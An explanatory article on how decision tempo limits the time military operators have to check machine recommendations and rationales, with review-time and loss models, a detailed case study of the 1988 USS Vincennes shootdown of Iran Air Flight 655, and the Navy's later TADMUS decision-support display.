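# Decision tempo and the time operators have to scrutinize machine rationales

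## How much explanation fits into the time available

Military decision-support systems are programs that recommend an action or rank the options while a person formally decides. They sort radar contacts into friendly and hostile, propose targets for air strikes and flag suspicious traffic on computer networks. Many also display a machine rationale, a reason for the recommendation that can be anything from a confidence score to a written argument. The people who receive it often have only seconds or minutes to act. This problem drew wide attention in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and has returned with AI-assisted targeting in the 2020s.

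Jacqueline Viteznik of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives an invented example in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026). An intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea sees a recommendation to fire on a fast attack craft that is closing on the carrier group. Software has combined satellite images, intercepted signals and records of past movements into a confidence score of 94 percent. The officer approves the strike after reading the score, without time to check whether the intercepted radio signal came from the vessel in the image or whether the software's training data included that type of hull seen from that angle.

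The officer's review time is the time between seeing the recommendation and having to approve it, reject it or let it run. It depends on the decision tempo, the rate at which decisions must be made. The threat, the adversary or a military's own production of targets can set that tempo.

### Two ways to run short

Review time is what remains after everything else has taken its share:

review time = deadline − detection − processing − time to act

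Detection is the time the sensors take to build a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed, height and assumed identity. Processing is the time the software takes to classify the track and display a recommendation. The time to act covers the order, the launch and the interceptor's flight.

For a closing threat, the deadline is distance divided by speed. An object that comes into view at 30 kilometres and flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, arrives in 100 seconds. Suppose that detection takes 20 seconds, processing 5 and the response 35. The operator then has 40 seconds for review. At twice the speed, the object arrives in 50 seconds, but the other steps still take 60, so there is no time for review. If a sensor picks up the slower object at 50 kilometres, the review time rises to about 107 seconds. Earlier decisions about where to put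 radars and how close to sail to a hostile coast therefore affect how much time the operator has.

Weapons that defend against projectiles already in flight leave the least time for explanation. Viteznik mentions Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. No one can read an explanation in that time, so any human judgment has to come before someone switches the system on.

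A queue produces a shortage of another kind. When software recommends targets faster than people can examine them, the average review time is

t = reviewers × hours / recommendations

Five reviewers working eight hours each have 40 hours between them. That allows 24 minutes per recommendation at 100 recommendations a day, 2.4 minutes at 1,000, and about 29 seconds at 5,000. Ten reviewers would have twice as long. Even if the targets are the same, the time for each recommendation changes with the number the commander chooses to process per day and the number of reviewers assigned.

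The queue formula gives an average, so a reviewer can spend an hour on one doubtful case if others wait or get less time. An operator facing an incoming missile can't extend the deadline this way. Many real situations combine both limits. A mobile rocket launcher in a list of 1,000 targets may drive away within minutes, which puts a physical deadline on one item in an organisational queue. Five missiles that arrive together leave one operator 8 seconds for each instead of 40 seconds for one. Extra staff and shorter target lists can solve the problem when a queue is the main cause of time pressure, but they help very little when the main cause is an approaching missile.

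### What a person can read

Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average for reading aloud is 183 words a minute, which roughly indicates how fast a colleague can relay an explanation over a headset.

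| Time | Slower reader (175 a minute) | Average reader (238) | Faster reader (300) | Read aloud (183) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 15 words | 20 words | 25 words | 15 words |
| 10 seconds | 29 | 40 | 50 | 31 |
| 20 seconds | 58 | 79 | 100 | 61 |
| 60 seconds | 175 | 238 | 300 | 183 |

Training is unlikely to raise these figures much. The eyes stop four or five times a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Brysbaert uses a rough calculation from the psychologist Mark Seidenberg to convert this to about 280 words a minute. Earlier reviewers of speed-reading research concluded that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. People who read English as a second language are slower than average, which matters for a multinational headquarters that works in English.

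The table probably overstates how much an operator can read at a console. The studies mostly measured people reading connected prose with nothing else to do, whereas an operator reads abbreviations and numbers while listening to voices in the headset. Scanning for a particular word is faster than reading, so an operator can pick out "hostile" or "94 percent" almost at once. But those are conclusions, and the operator still has to read the reasons for them.

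Verifying a recommendation takes more than reading its rationale. The operator has to check the recommendation against evidence that does not depend on the machine's conclusion. If a program misidentifies a vessel because it has matched the wrong radio signal to it, a rationale built from that match will be coherent but wrong. The officer on the destroyer could read every word and find no fault. To catch the error, she would have to check other evidence, such as the raw bearing of the signal, another ship's radar picture, or a camera. For aircraft, she could use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which an aircraft answers a coded query, but this is an independent check only if the software has not already used the answer.

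Reading the rationale, checking it and making a decision all take up the same review time. If an operator has 20 seconds and needs 10 to find and compare a second source and 3 to decide and press a key, 7 seconds are left for reading, or about 28 words. A rationale for that operator has to include the one fact most worth checking and where to look for it.

### The forms a rationale takes

A confidence score is the shortest form of explanation. It takes a second to read and gives the reader nothing to check. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, distinguishes several sources of uncertainty that such a number can combine. The data may be missing, old or contradictory. The algorithm may have classified good data wrongly. The forecast of what happens next may be wrong, or the proposed action may fail to bring about the intended result. An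 officer cannot tell from a score of 94 percent which of these accounts for the remaining 6 percent. Displaying confidence also changed how long people took to decide in experiments that the National Academies cite.

A list of evidence takes longer to read but points to things a person can look up. Some researchers want displays to include the raw data that went into an assessment, so that operators can notice what is missing. A trace of the program's reasoning is longer still. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, produced this kind of explanation by listing the rules it had applied. Critics call the extreme version a soliloquy, in which the machine gives all of its reasoning, including much that the listener did not want and some that the listener cannot follow. Language models can now also produce fluent prose arguments of any length.

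Deep learning systems pose a further difficulty because they do not work by readable rules, so a second method often has to construct the explanation after the fact. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) warns that such explanations may not be useful in real-time decisions. It favours giving people information about the situation from outside the model. In the naval case, that might be the normal fishing traffic in the area, which an officer can take in before any recommendation appears.

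The National Academies similarly distinguish display transparency, which continuously shows what the system is doing, from explainability, which explains afterward why it did something. In the committee's expert judgment, people under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion. The committee says research is still needed on when to present each kind of information.

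### When the time runs out

With a person in the loop, the system acts only if that person approves, whereas with a person on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. If the operator is still reading a long rationale when time runs out, the first arrangement prevents the shot, which endangers the ship, and the second allows it, which endangers whoever is being targeted.

On-the-loop control may not prevent individual errors when operations are fast or very numerous. The National Academies write that people are not expected to be able to step in before an error occurs in such situations. People can still switch the automation off or change its settings to prevent the next error.

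Neither arrangement guarantees operators a set number of seconds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and an interface "readily understandable to trained operators". An interface can be understandable and still appear on the screen for only four seconds. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain.

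According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS argues for a wider definition of a weapon system, under which the whole software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it could itself count as a weapon.

### What the operator needs to know

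Researchers call an operator's grasp of events situation awareness. The National Academies use the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator on the destroyer perceives a small vessel and a radio signal, comprehends that the two belong together and that the vessel is armed, and projects that it will soon be within range of the carrier.

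Each level depends on the one before, and each takes time. A recommendation to fire gives the officer only the result of this process, so she can know what the machine proposes while having perceived almost nothing herself. A useful rationale gives her the missing information from the lower levels.

To estimate how long the levels take, Viteznik draws on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness, and understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. She acknowledges that there is little comparable research on weapons. The analogy is also imperfect. A console operator may need less time than a driver who looks up from a phone, because the operator may already be watching when the alert comes. But the operator may also need more time, because the console shows symbols for objects many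 kilometres away, while the driver sees the road directly.

People who cannot build their own picture in time have to decide how far to trust the machine's, and they may trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, which experiments usually measure as overreliance. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide.

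Operators are less likely to check a recommendation adequately when their attention is divided. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The 40 seconds in the earlier example are therefore a maximum. An operator who also has to answer the radio and watch two other tracks may spend ten seconds on the recommendation.

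An operator who has no time to verify a machine's output can do little except accept or reject nearly all of it. These responses look like automation bias and algorithm aversion, respectively, but better character or training would not enable the operator to exercise judgment without more time.

### When an explanation helps

A simple model, devised here and not taken from the literature, makes the trade-off explicit:

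expected loss = e × m(t) × C + h(t) × W

Here e is the system's error rate, m(t) is the share of those errors that the reviewer still misses after t seconds, and C measures the harm from a wrong action, such as civilian deaths or fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces by mistake). h(t) is the chance that waiting t seconds causes harm, and W measures that harm. A longer review lowers m(t) but raises h(t). An explanation helps only if it lowers m(t) within the time available.

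Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and that each wrong action or harmful delay results in a loss of 1,000 units.

| Review time | Errors missed | Loss from errors | Loss from waiting, closing missile | Total, closing missile | Loss from waiting, fixed target | Total, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 90% | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
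| 60 seconds | 30% | 15 | 50 | 65 | 1 | 16 |

Deciding after 20 seconds is the best of the three choices against the missile. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the longest review is easily the best, because deciding sooner lets more errors through and has no benefit.

A 120-word written rationale would take the reviewer about 30 seconds to read. After 20 seconds the reviewer has read two thirds of it and checked nothing, so the share of errors missed stays at 60 percent at best. After 60 seconds the reviewer has read it all and spent 30 seconds checking. If this halves the share of errors missed, to 15 percent, the total loss falls from 16 to 8.5 for the fixed target and from 65 to 57.5 for the missile. For the missile, that is still worse than deciding after 20 seconds without an explanation, so the rationale is useful only for the fixed target.

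An explanation can also raise m, the share of errors the operator misses. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust, at the risk of overreliance, even when they contained nothing new. This is partly because people judge by manner as well as content. They may trust a system that talks like a pilot as they would a pilot, whatever it says, and checking its reasoning takes longer. If a fluent rationale raised m after 20 seconds from 60 to 70 percent, the loss against the missile would rise from 40 to 45, and the operator would have done better without the rationale.

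The variables e and m are also not independent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Part of the gain from better software is therefore lost because reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors. If engineers halved the error rate to 2.5 percent, but reviewers relaxed and missed 90 percent of errors after 20 seconds of review, the loss from errors would fall from 30 to 22.5 instead of to 15.

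The model does not count correct recommendations that people wrongly reject. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation misses no errors and so scores perfectly on the first term, even though real missiles get through. A fuller version would add a third term for these wrongful rejections. This sets a stricter standard for explanations, because a rationale must make people more suspicious of wrong recommendations without making them equally suspicious of right ones.

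Explanations given in training or debriefing use none of the review time. A crew that has studied a system's typical mistakes in training, or gone over yesterday's errors in a debriefing, starts with a lower m. The National Academies describe a disagreement about how much explanation can be moved to these periods. Some researchers think that operators in combat will be too overloaded to evaluate a system's performance, so they have to learn to understand it before or after the mission. Others answer that systems that keep learning can change after training, and that a crew relying on what it was taught may then have an outdated picture of the machine.

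## 1988: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

In a training exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes picked out 17 attacking aircraft from the surrounding traffic, mainly by using Mode IV, an encrypted IFF reply that only friendly military aircraft can send. This method could not help them recognise an airliner. On 3 July, near the Strait of Hormuz, the Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

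The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile controls. The fullest account of how the crew used it is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote endorsements that sometimes disagreed with him and with each other. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare the crew's memories with the data the computers held at each moment.

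### Seven minutes

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the Airbus over the runway |
| 0649 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew broadcast the first warning |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
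| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| after 0653:45 | 15 to 12 | 11,000 to 12,370 | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 0654:05 | about 11 | about 12,500 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 0654:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

When the Airbus took off, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. At 0650Z (Greenwich time, three hours behind the ship's clocks), one of its guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where Captain Will Rogers was directing the battle. Rogers considered the boats the more immediate threat and kept his display on them. He followed the aircraft mainly through his officers' reports.

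The investigation gives several figures for how long Rogers had to decide, because they start from different moments. Crist counted 7 minutes and 5 seconds from the first detection to the decision to fire. Nearly half of that had passed before Rogers learned of a possible threat. Fogarty put the time he had left at about 3 minutes 40 seconds, Crist at about four minutes, and Crowe at under five. Crist thought the real decision window was less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. The decision came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of falling altitude. After Rogers turned the key, the launch took 17 seconds and the missiles flew for 21.

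Crowe estimated that the contact was closing at 5 to 6 miles a minute. Rogers had to act before it came much closer than 10 miles, to leave room to fire again and to stay out of range of the Maverick missiles it might carry. The operator reported an F-14 at 34 miles, which left Rogers 24 miles, or a little over four minutes, to act.

### How an airliner became an F-14

An operator gave the Airbus its first label, "unknown assumed enemy", as it crossed the coast, because standing orders required crews in the Gulf to mark every track that originated in Iran that way. Crist later directed that the guidance be corrected.

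The second label came from an IFF reading taken at the wrong location. Civil and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But the operator responsible for identification was using a separate IFF panel with a range gate, which sets the distance from which the panel accepts replies. According to Fogarty, the operator selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed near the airfield because operators had to move it by hand.

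Atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals travel unusually far. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have reached the ship and appeared on the panel as if the Airbus had sent it. The operator saw Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and used the internal voice circuit to report a possible F-14.

Several people in the room remembered a report of F-14s from the ship's intelligence team, which denied making one. Another operator attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. The label was the closest thing Rogers had to a machine rationale. He could read it in under a second, but the screen did not show that it was based on one momentary signal from a separate panel. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the command team, queried the aircraft again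 and got only Mode III, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

The identification operator checked the airline schedule when the track appeared, but the flight was 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident (Cox, 2018), adds that the room was dark and the time zones were confusing. At 0651 an officer jumped up and correctly called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the officer had no displayed evidence to support this hypothesis over the label.

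The crew also treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. The ships broadcast warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but none on the air traffic control frequencies, which the pilot was using. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with two control centres to monitor the distress channel. Several warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so he might not have realised they were meant for him even if he had heard them. A 1993 U.S. Naval Institute case study cites a later Navy report that only one message was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. The frigate USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch. The standard briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had warned that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so silence there could hardly distinguish a fighter from an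 airliner.

### The false reports of descent

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the Airbus was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared the gun battle was distracting the officers, and towards the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, although Crowe doubted they had reached that conclusion independently.

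The tapes show that Flight 655 climbed continuously. Rogers's chief air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a small read-out in front of him, but he did not look at it before passing on the report that the aircraft was descending. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable.

Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an error they called scenario fulfilment. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military software accidents, cites later examinations that attribute the error to information overload and unwieldy displays instead. Fogarty suggested two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers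 on his screen.

Cox gives another explanation as fact. The Vincennes first tracked the Airbus as number 4474, then adopted the Sides's number, 4131. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 after the system had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the accurate answer he received described the jet rather than the Airbus. *Machine Failing* credits this reconstruction to Captain Kristen Dotterway and treats it as possible. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vincennes incident*, also explores it.

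Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers by checking whether two aircraft had shared number 4131, but the theory concerns the abandoned number, 4474. His timeline gives the theory some support. A British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and at 0652 someone on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the Airbus flying at about 450 knots, but the tapes show about 385. However, the coordinator who made the descent reports remembered the change to 4131, and the tapes don't record what Rogers and his two closest advisers selected on their consoles. Confused track numbers may explain the wrong speed, but there is little evidence that they caused the descent reports.

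The mistake persisted well after the engagement. Several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the Airbus reached 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Crowe's first public statements said the aircraft was diving at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor and at more than 500 miles an hour. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) describes how Fogarty's report contradicted each of these points.

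### What Aegis recorded and what it displayed

Two recent accounts differ on whether the crew trusted Aegis too little or too much. Kahn and colleagues, who ran an experiment with West Point cadets in 2025, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion and cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which presents the shootdown as a case of bias against the automation. According to an article from the Stanley Center, Aegis "incorrectly identified" the airliner as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much to question it.

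The investigation supports neither version. In his endorsement, Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, speed, climb and Mode III code. A person who knew the local codes could infer from these that it was an airliner, and operators on the Sides did. But the system never displayed "civilian", so the crew had no such output to reject. The label "assumed enemy" came from a standing order, and "F-14" came from people.

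Kahn and colleagues' claim does have a basis in the report. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own system. The crew disregarded accurate measurements and trusted one another's spoken reports, failing to verify them against the instruments.

The display design made that comparison harder than it needed to be. The large screens could show a track's course, speed and identity, along with a typed label of up to 24 characters, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on the small read-outs at individual consoles, and no display showed whether it was rising or falling. To tell, an operator had to remember one number, wait, and compare it with the next. In the last seconds the Airbus was climbing at about 26 feet a second, so two readings five seconds apart would have differed by only about 130 feet in a five-digit number.

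At least one engineer had foreseen the difficulty. Matt Jaffe worked on Aegis at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s and had served on ships with its forerunners in the Vietnam War. *Machine Failing* reports that he asked for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing, but lost the argument after screaming at his boss. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Tests also did not reveal how the displays would work in a confused situation, partly because crews could often guess the timing and direction of a simulated attack. *Machine Failing* also notes that the investigation report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

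Crowe recommended that the Navy examine a way to display "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. After visiting a mock-up of the system, he also wanted the most important information shown separately in one place, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. Navy researchers worked on this problem through the 1990s. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a range gate that would automatically follow the selected aircraft, but neither his changes nor Crowe's would have given Rogers a longer explanation to read.

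### Whether one word could have changed the decision

The word "climbing" beside the track would have been the fact most likely to help in the last half-minute, and Rogers could have read it in about a second. Even a glance at the existing read-out, which showed 12,370 feet, would have exposed the false report, because the coordinator believed that the aircraft had reached 11,000 feet and then started down.

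Crowe doubted that this would have settled the matter. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away was still low enough to attack, and that Rogers had many other reasons for concern. The contact had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship during a gun battle, and had not answered warnings. Rogers had also announced his intention to fire at 20 miles before anyone told him that the aircraft was descending. Crist, however, listed the reported descent as the most important thing Rogers had been told and wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal".

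A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how both could have a point. Suppose that before hearing about the altitude, Rogers put the odds at 4 to 1 that the aircraft was hostile, a probability of 80 percent. Suppose also that at this range 20 percent of attackers would be climbing and 80 percent descending, while 98 percent of airliners that had just taken off would be climbing and 2 percent descending. The updated odds are

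odds after the report = odds before × (share of attackers that fit the report / share of airliners that fit it)

If Rogers learns that the aircraft is climbing, the odds of an attack become 4 × 0.20/0.98, or about 0.8 to 1, a probability of roughly 45 percent. If he hears the false report that it is descending, they become 4 × 0.80/0.02, or 160 to 1, a probability of more than 99 percent. Even with the correct report, though, a captain who believes there is a 45 percent chance of an attack may still fire.

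Correcting the IFF reading would have taken effect earlier. If the range gate had followed the Airbus, the Mode II code would probably not have appeared, and Rogers would have had about four minutes without the F-14 label. Crowe judged that this error was not critical either, because the contact would still have been an assumed enemy and an attacker could send a civilian code or none. But the label also affected what other people did. Headquarters in Bahrain, which could not check the data, agreed to engage an F-14. The coordinator was already convinced that he was tracking an F-14 when he reported that the aircraft was descending. Without the label, the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" might have received a fuller response than a raised hand.

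Crowe's argument is weakest where he considers each error separately and concludes that none alone would have changed the outcome. Fogarty listed 16 grounds for the decision, and Rogers acted on their combined weight. The false Mode II code and the false descent were among them, and the F-14's possible weapons mattered only because of the false identification. Removing all three would have left a much weaker case for firing. Crowe's reasoning also leaves an airliner with almost no way to prove itself harmless, since he accepts that an attacker might imitate its code, route and altitude. A better display can help only if the captain is willing to treat some of what it shows as a reason not to fire.

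### What the captain of the Sides concluded

Commander David Carlson, on the frigate Sides about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was following the same track. He had also heard it was an F-14. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that within moments he judged it no threat and gave his tactical action officer the reasons: "He's climbing. He's slow. I don't see any radar emissions." He also knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. Carlson had ordered his crew to point missile-control radar at the aircraft, a warning that normally made Iranian military aircraft turn for home, but this one kept going. Airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such a radar, so its lack of reaction was a small clue that it was civilian.

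By his own account, Carlson still thought the aircraft was an F-14, though a harmless one. Cox writes instead that Carlson recognised an airliner and kept quiet because he assumed Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. When Carlson heard that Rogers meant to fire, he went through the evidence again and told himself that a captain with an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team "must know something I don't know". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, operators elsewhere in the room identified the commercial code almost as the Vincennes fired, and Carlson learned of this minutes after the Airbus had fallen into the sea. He accepted part of the blame for not pressing for a second look.

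Carlson also maintained that the available information, properly processed, would have been enough to prevent the shootdown. His judgment is good evidence that a person could interpret the aircraft's altitude, speed and emissions in seconds. It is weaker evidence about what Rogers could have done, because the aircraft was not heading for Carlson's ship, the Sides, none of his crew were shouting that it was diving, and he was not in a gun battle.

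### The cost of waiting

Rogers and his crew had a recent reason to fear hesitating. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet in the Gulf mistook the frigate USS Stark for a target and hit it with two Exocet missiles. The Stark's crew had tracked the jet and called it by radio but did not fire, and 37 sailors died. Crowe wrote that commanders received revised rules of engagement after the attack, with emphasis on the fact that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty included the Stark attack among the grounds for Rogers's decision.

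The Stark's crew waited, and their ship was hit. On the Vincennes, waiting would have saved 290 people, but Rogers could not know that when he turned the key. If he had waited another 20 seconds, the missiles would have met the aircraft at roughly 6 miles instead of 8. That would have increased the danger from a real attacker and reduced the chance of a second shot, but it would also have given his adviser ample time to look at the altitude.

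Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, partly because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals. This gave him about another minute and a half, but it didn't help, because nobody checked the altitude or the IFF code against the system's own data, and verifying them was nobody's job. The false descent reports arrived at the end of that time.

Rogers's staffing arrangements made this less likely. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio, and had left a less experienced officer in the usual coordinating post. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check. Crowe proposed that an officer in one of these two positions should confirm any important report that changes the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire.

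### Why the ship was so close

Crowe attributed the shortage of time to geography. He wrote that Aegis normally gives a crew more time because its radar has a long range, but that this advantage shrinks near an enemy airfield, and no machine can change the distance. He held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunboat fight and for letting an airliner fly into it.

Critics replied that Rogers had chosen to be there. Cox recounts that he took the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station towards the strait, that the destroyer squadron commander overruled the move, and that Rogers turned back at full speed after gunboats fired near his helicopter. The helicopter's pilot admitted under oath that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. The cruiser then crossed into Iranian waters, which the first public version of the report omitted. According to the U.S. Naval Institute,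 Rogers received permission to fire at 0641Z, and the boats turned towards him only at 0642Z. Carlson, who had watched the Vincennes for a month, wrote that restraint was "not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* (1989).

This criticism bears directly on how much time the crew had. At 6 miles a minute, an aircraft takes more than eight minutes to fly 50 miles, longer than the whole interval from detection to missile launch. Once the Airbus was in the air, its speed and distance determined how long the crew had to decide. The decision to pursue the gunboats had already determined how close the Vincennes was to the runway and how much attention its captain could give the aircraft.

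## The 1990s: a Navy display that showed its reasons

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Office of Naval Research began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers studied how stress affects decisions on warships and looked for ways to reduce errors. They developed training and built a decision-support system for the captain and the tactical action officer, who make a ship's combat decisions.

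*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype and an experiment in which experienced officers used it under time pressure. Most of the display was graphics for quick decisions, but one panel, Basis for Assessment, listed the software's reasons for labelling an aircraft a threat.

### How officers assess an aircraft

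The designers started from a 1993 study of decision-making in Aegis combat information centres. When officers there assessed a situation, 87 percent of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something they had met before, and 12 percent involved building a story to explain the events. When they chose what to do, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement in 94 percent of cases and worked out a more general strategy from experience in 6 percent.

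Both habits match theories in psychology. In recognition-primed decision making, a model developed by Gary Klein, an experienced person recognises the type of situation, recalls a response that has worked before and checks that it is feasible. In explanation-based reasoning, people arrange the evidence into a causal story for each possible conclusion. If a fact doesn't fit, they add an assumption to explain it, for instance that a silent pilot has a broken radio.

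Older decision aids followed a more formal procedure. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) lists its steps: identify every option, choose and weight the criteria, score each option on each criterion, and add up the results. Even three options and six criteria require 18 scores, which would take 36 seconds at two seconds each. That is most of the review time in many air-defence engagements. Recognition takes far less time, and experienced officers already relied on it.

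Recognition works best when people can compare information by eye, but on the Navy's existing displays officers had to compare it from memory. In baseline tests without the new display, experienced teams confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another, much as people on the Vincennes had done. Some teams also kept their first threat assessment for a whole scenario, regardless of later information. A graph of an aircraft's path over the past few minutes removes the need to remember earlier values, but a paragraph of text would add to the officers' work.

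The 87 percent figure counts exchanges of information, not their importance, and the officers in the study had no tool to help them build a story, so it doesn't show that stories matter little. Matching also fails on the contacts most likely to cause a disaster. Hutchins and colleagues explain that officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was in this middle range when the Vincennes fired. An officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge identity and intent, and in many cases two or three of them are inconclusive.

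### What was on the screen

The designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, distinguishes a command display, which gives an instruction without the reasons, from a status display, which gives the facts that would justify one. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the situation from the instruction. The designers therefore built mainly status displays and kept the raw data available on request.

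| Module | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Track Summary | Labelled data on the selected aircraft, such as speed, altitude and bearing | To find one value quickly |
| Track Profile | A graph of altitude against range, with the aircraft's past path and both sides' weapon ranges | To see what the aircraft has been doing and who could shoot |
| Response Manager | Bars marking when each planned action is due | To keep track of warnings and other steps |
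| Comparison to Norms | Coloured squares for data that fit or do not fit a typical threat | To match features at a glance |
| Track Priority List and Alerts | The most urgent contacts and recent events | To avoid fixing on one aircraft |
| Basis for Assessment | Evidence for and against the threat label, missing data and assumptions | To weigh conflicting evidence |

The designers put the Track Summary, Track Profile and Response Manager in the upper half of the screen, for quick decisions on whether to shoot. They put Basis for Assessment in the lower half, with the other modules for more detailed analysis. DSS-2, the version that followed the experiment, had an arrow beside the altitude that showed whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. In 1988, Admiral Crowe had asked the Navy to look into such an indicator.

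Basis for Assessment began with the software's label (threat, non-threat or unknown). Below that, it listed the data that supported the label, the data that contradicted it, the data that were missing, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The designers hoped that the contrary evidence would keep officers from clinging to a first impression.

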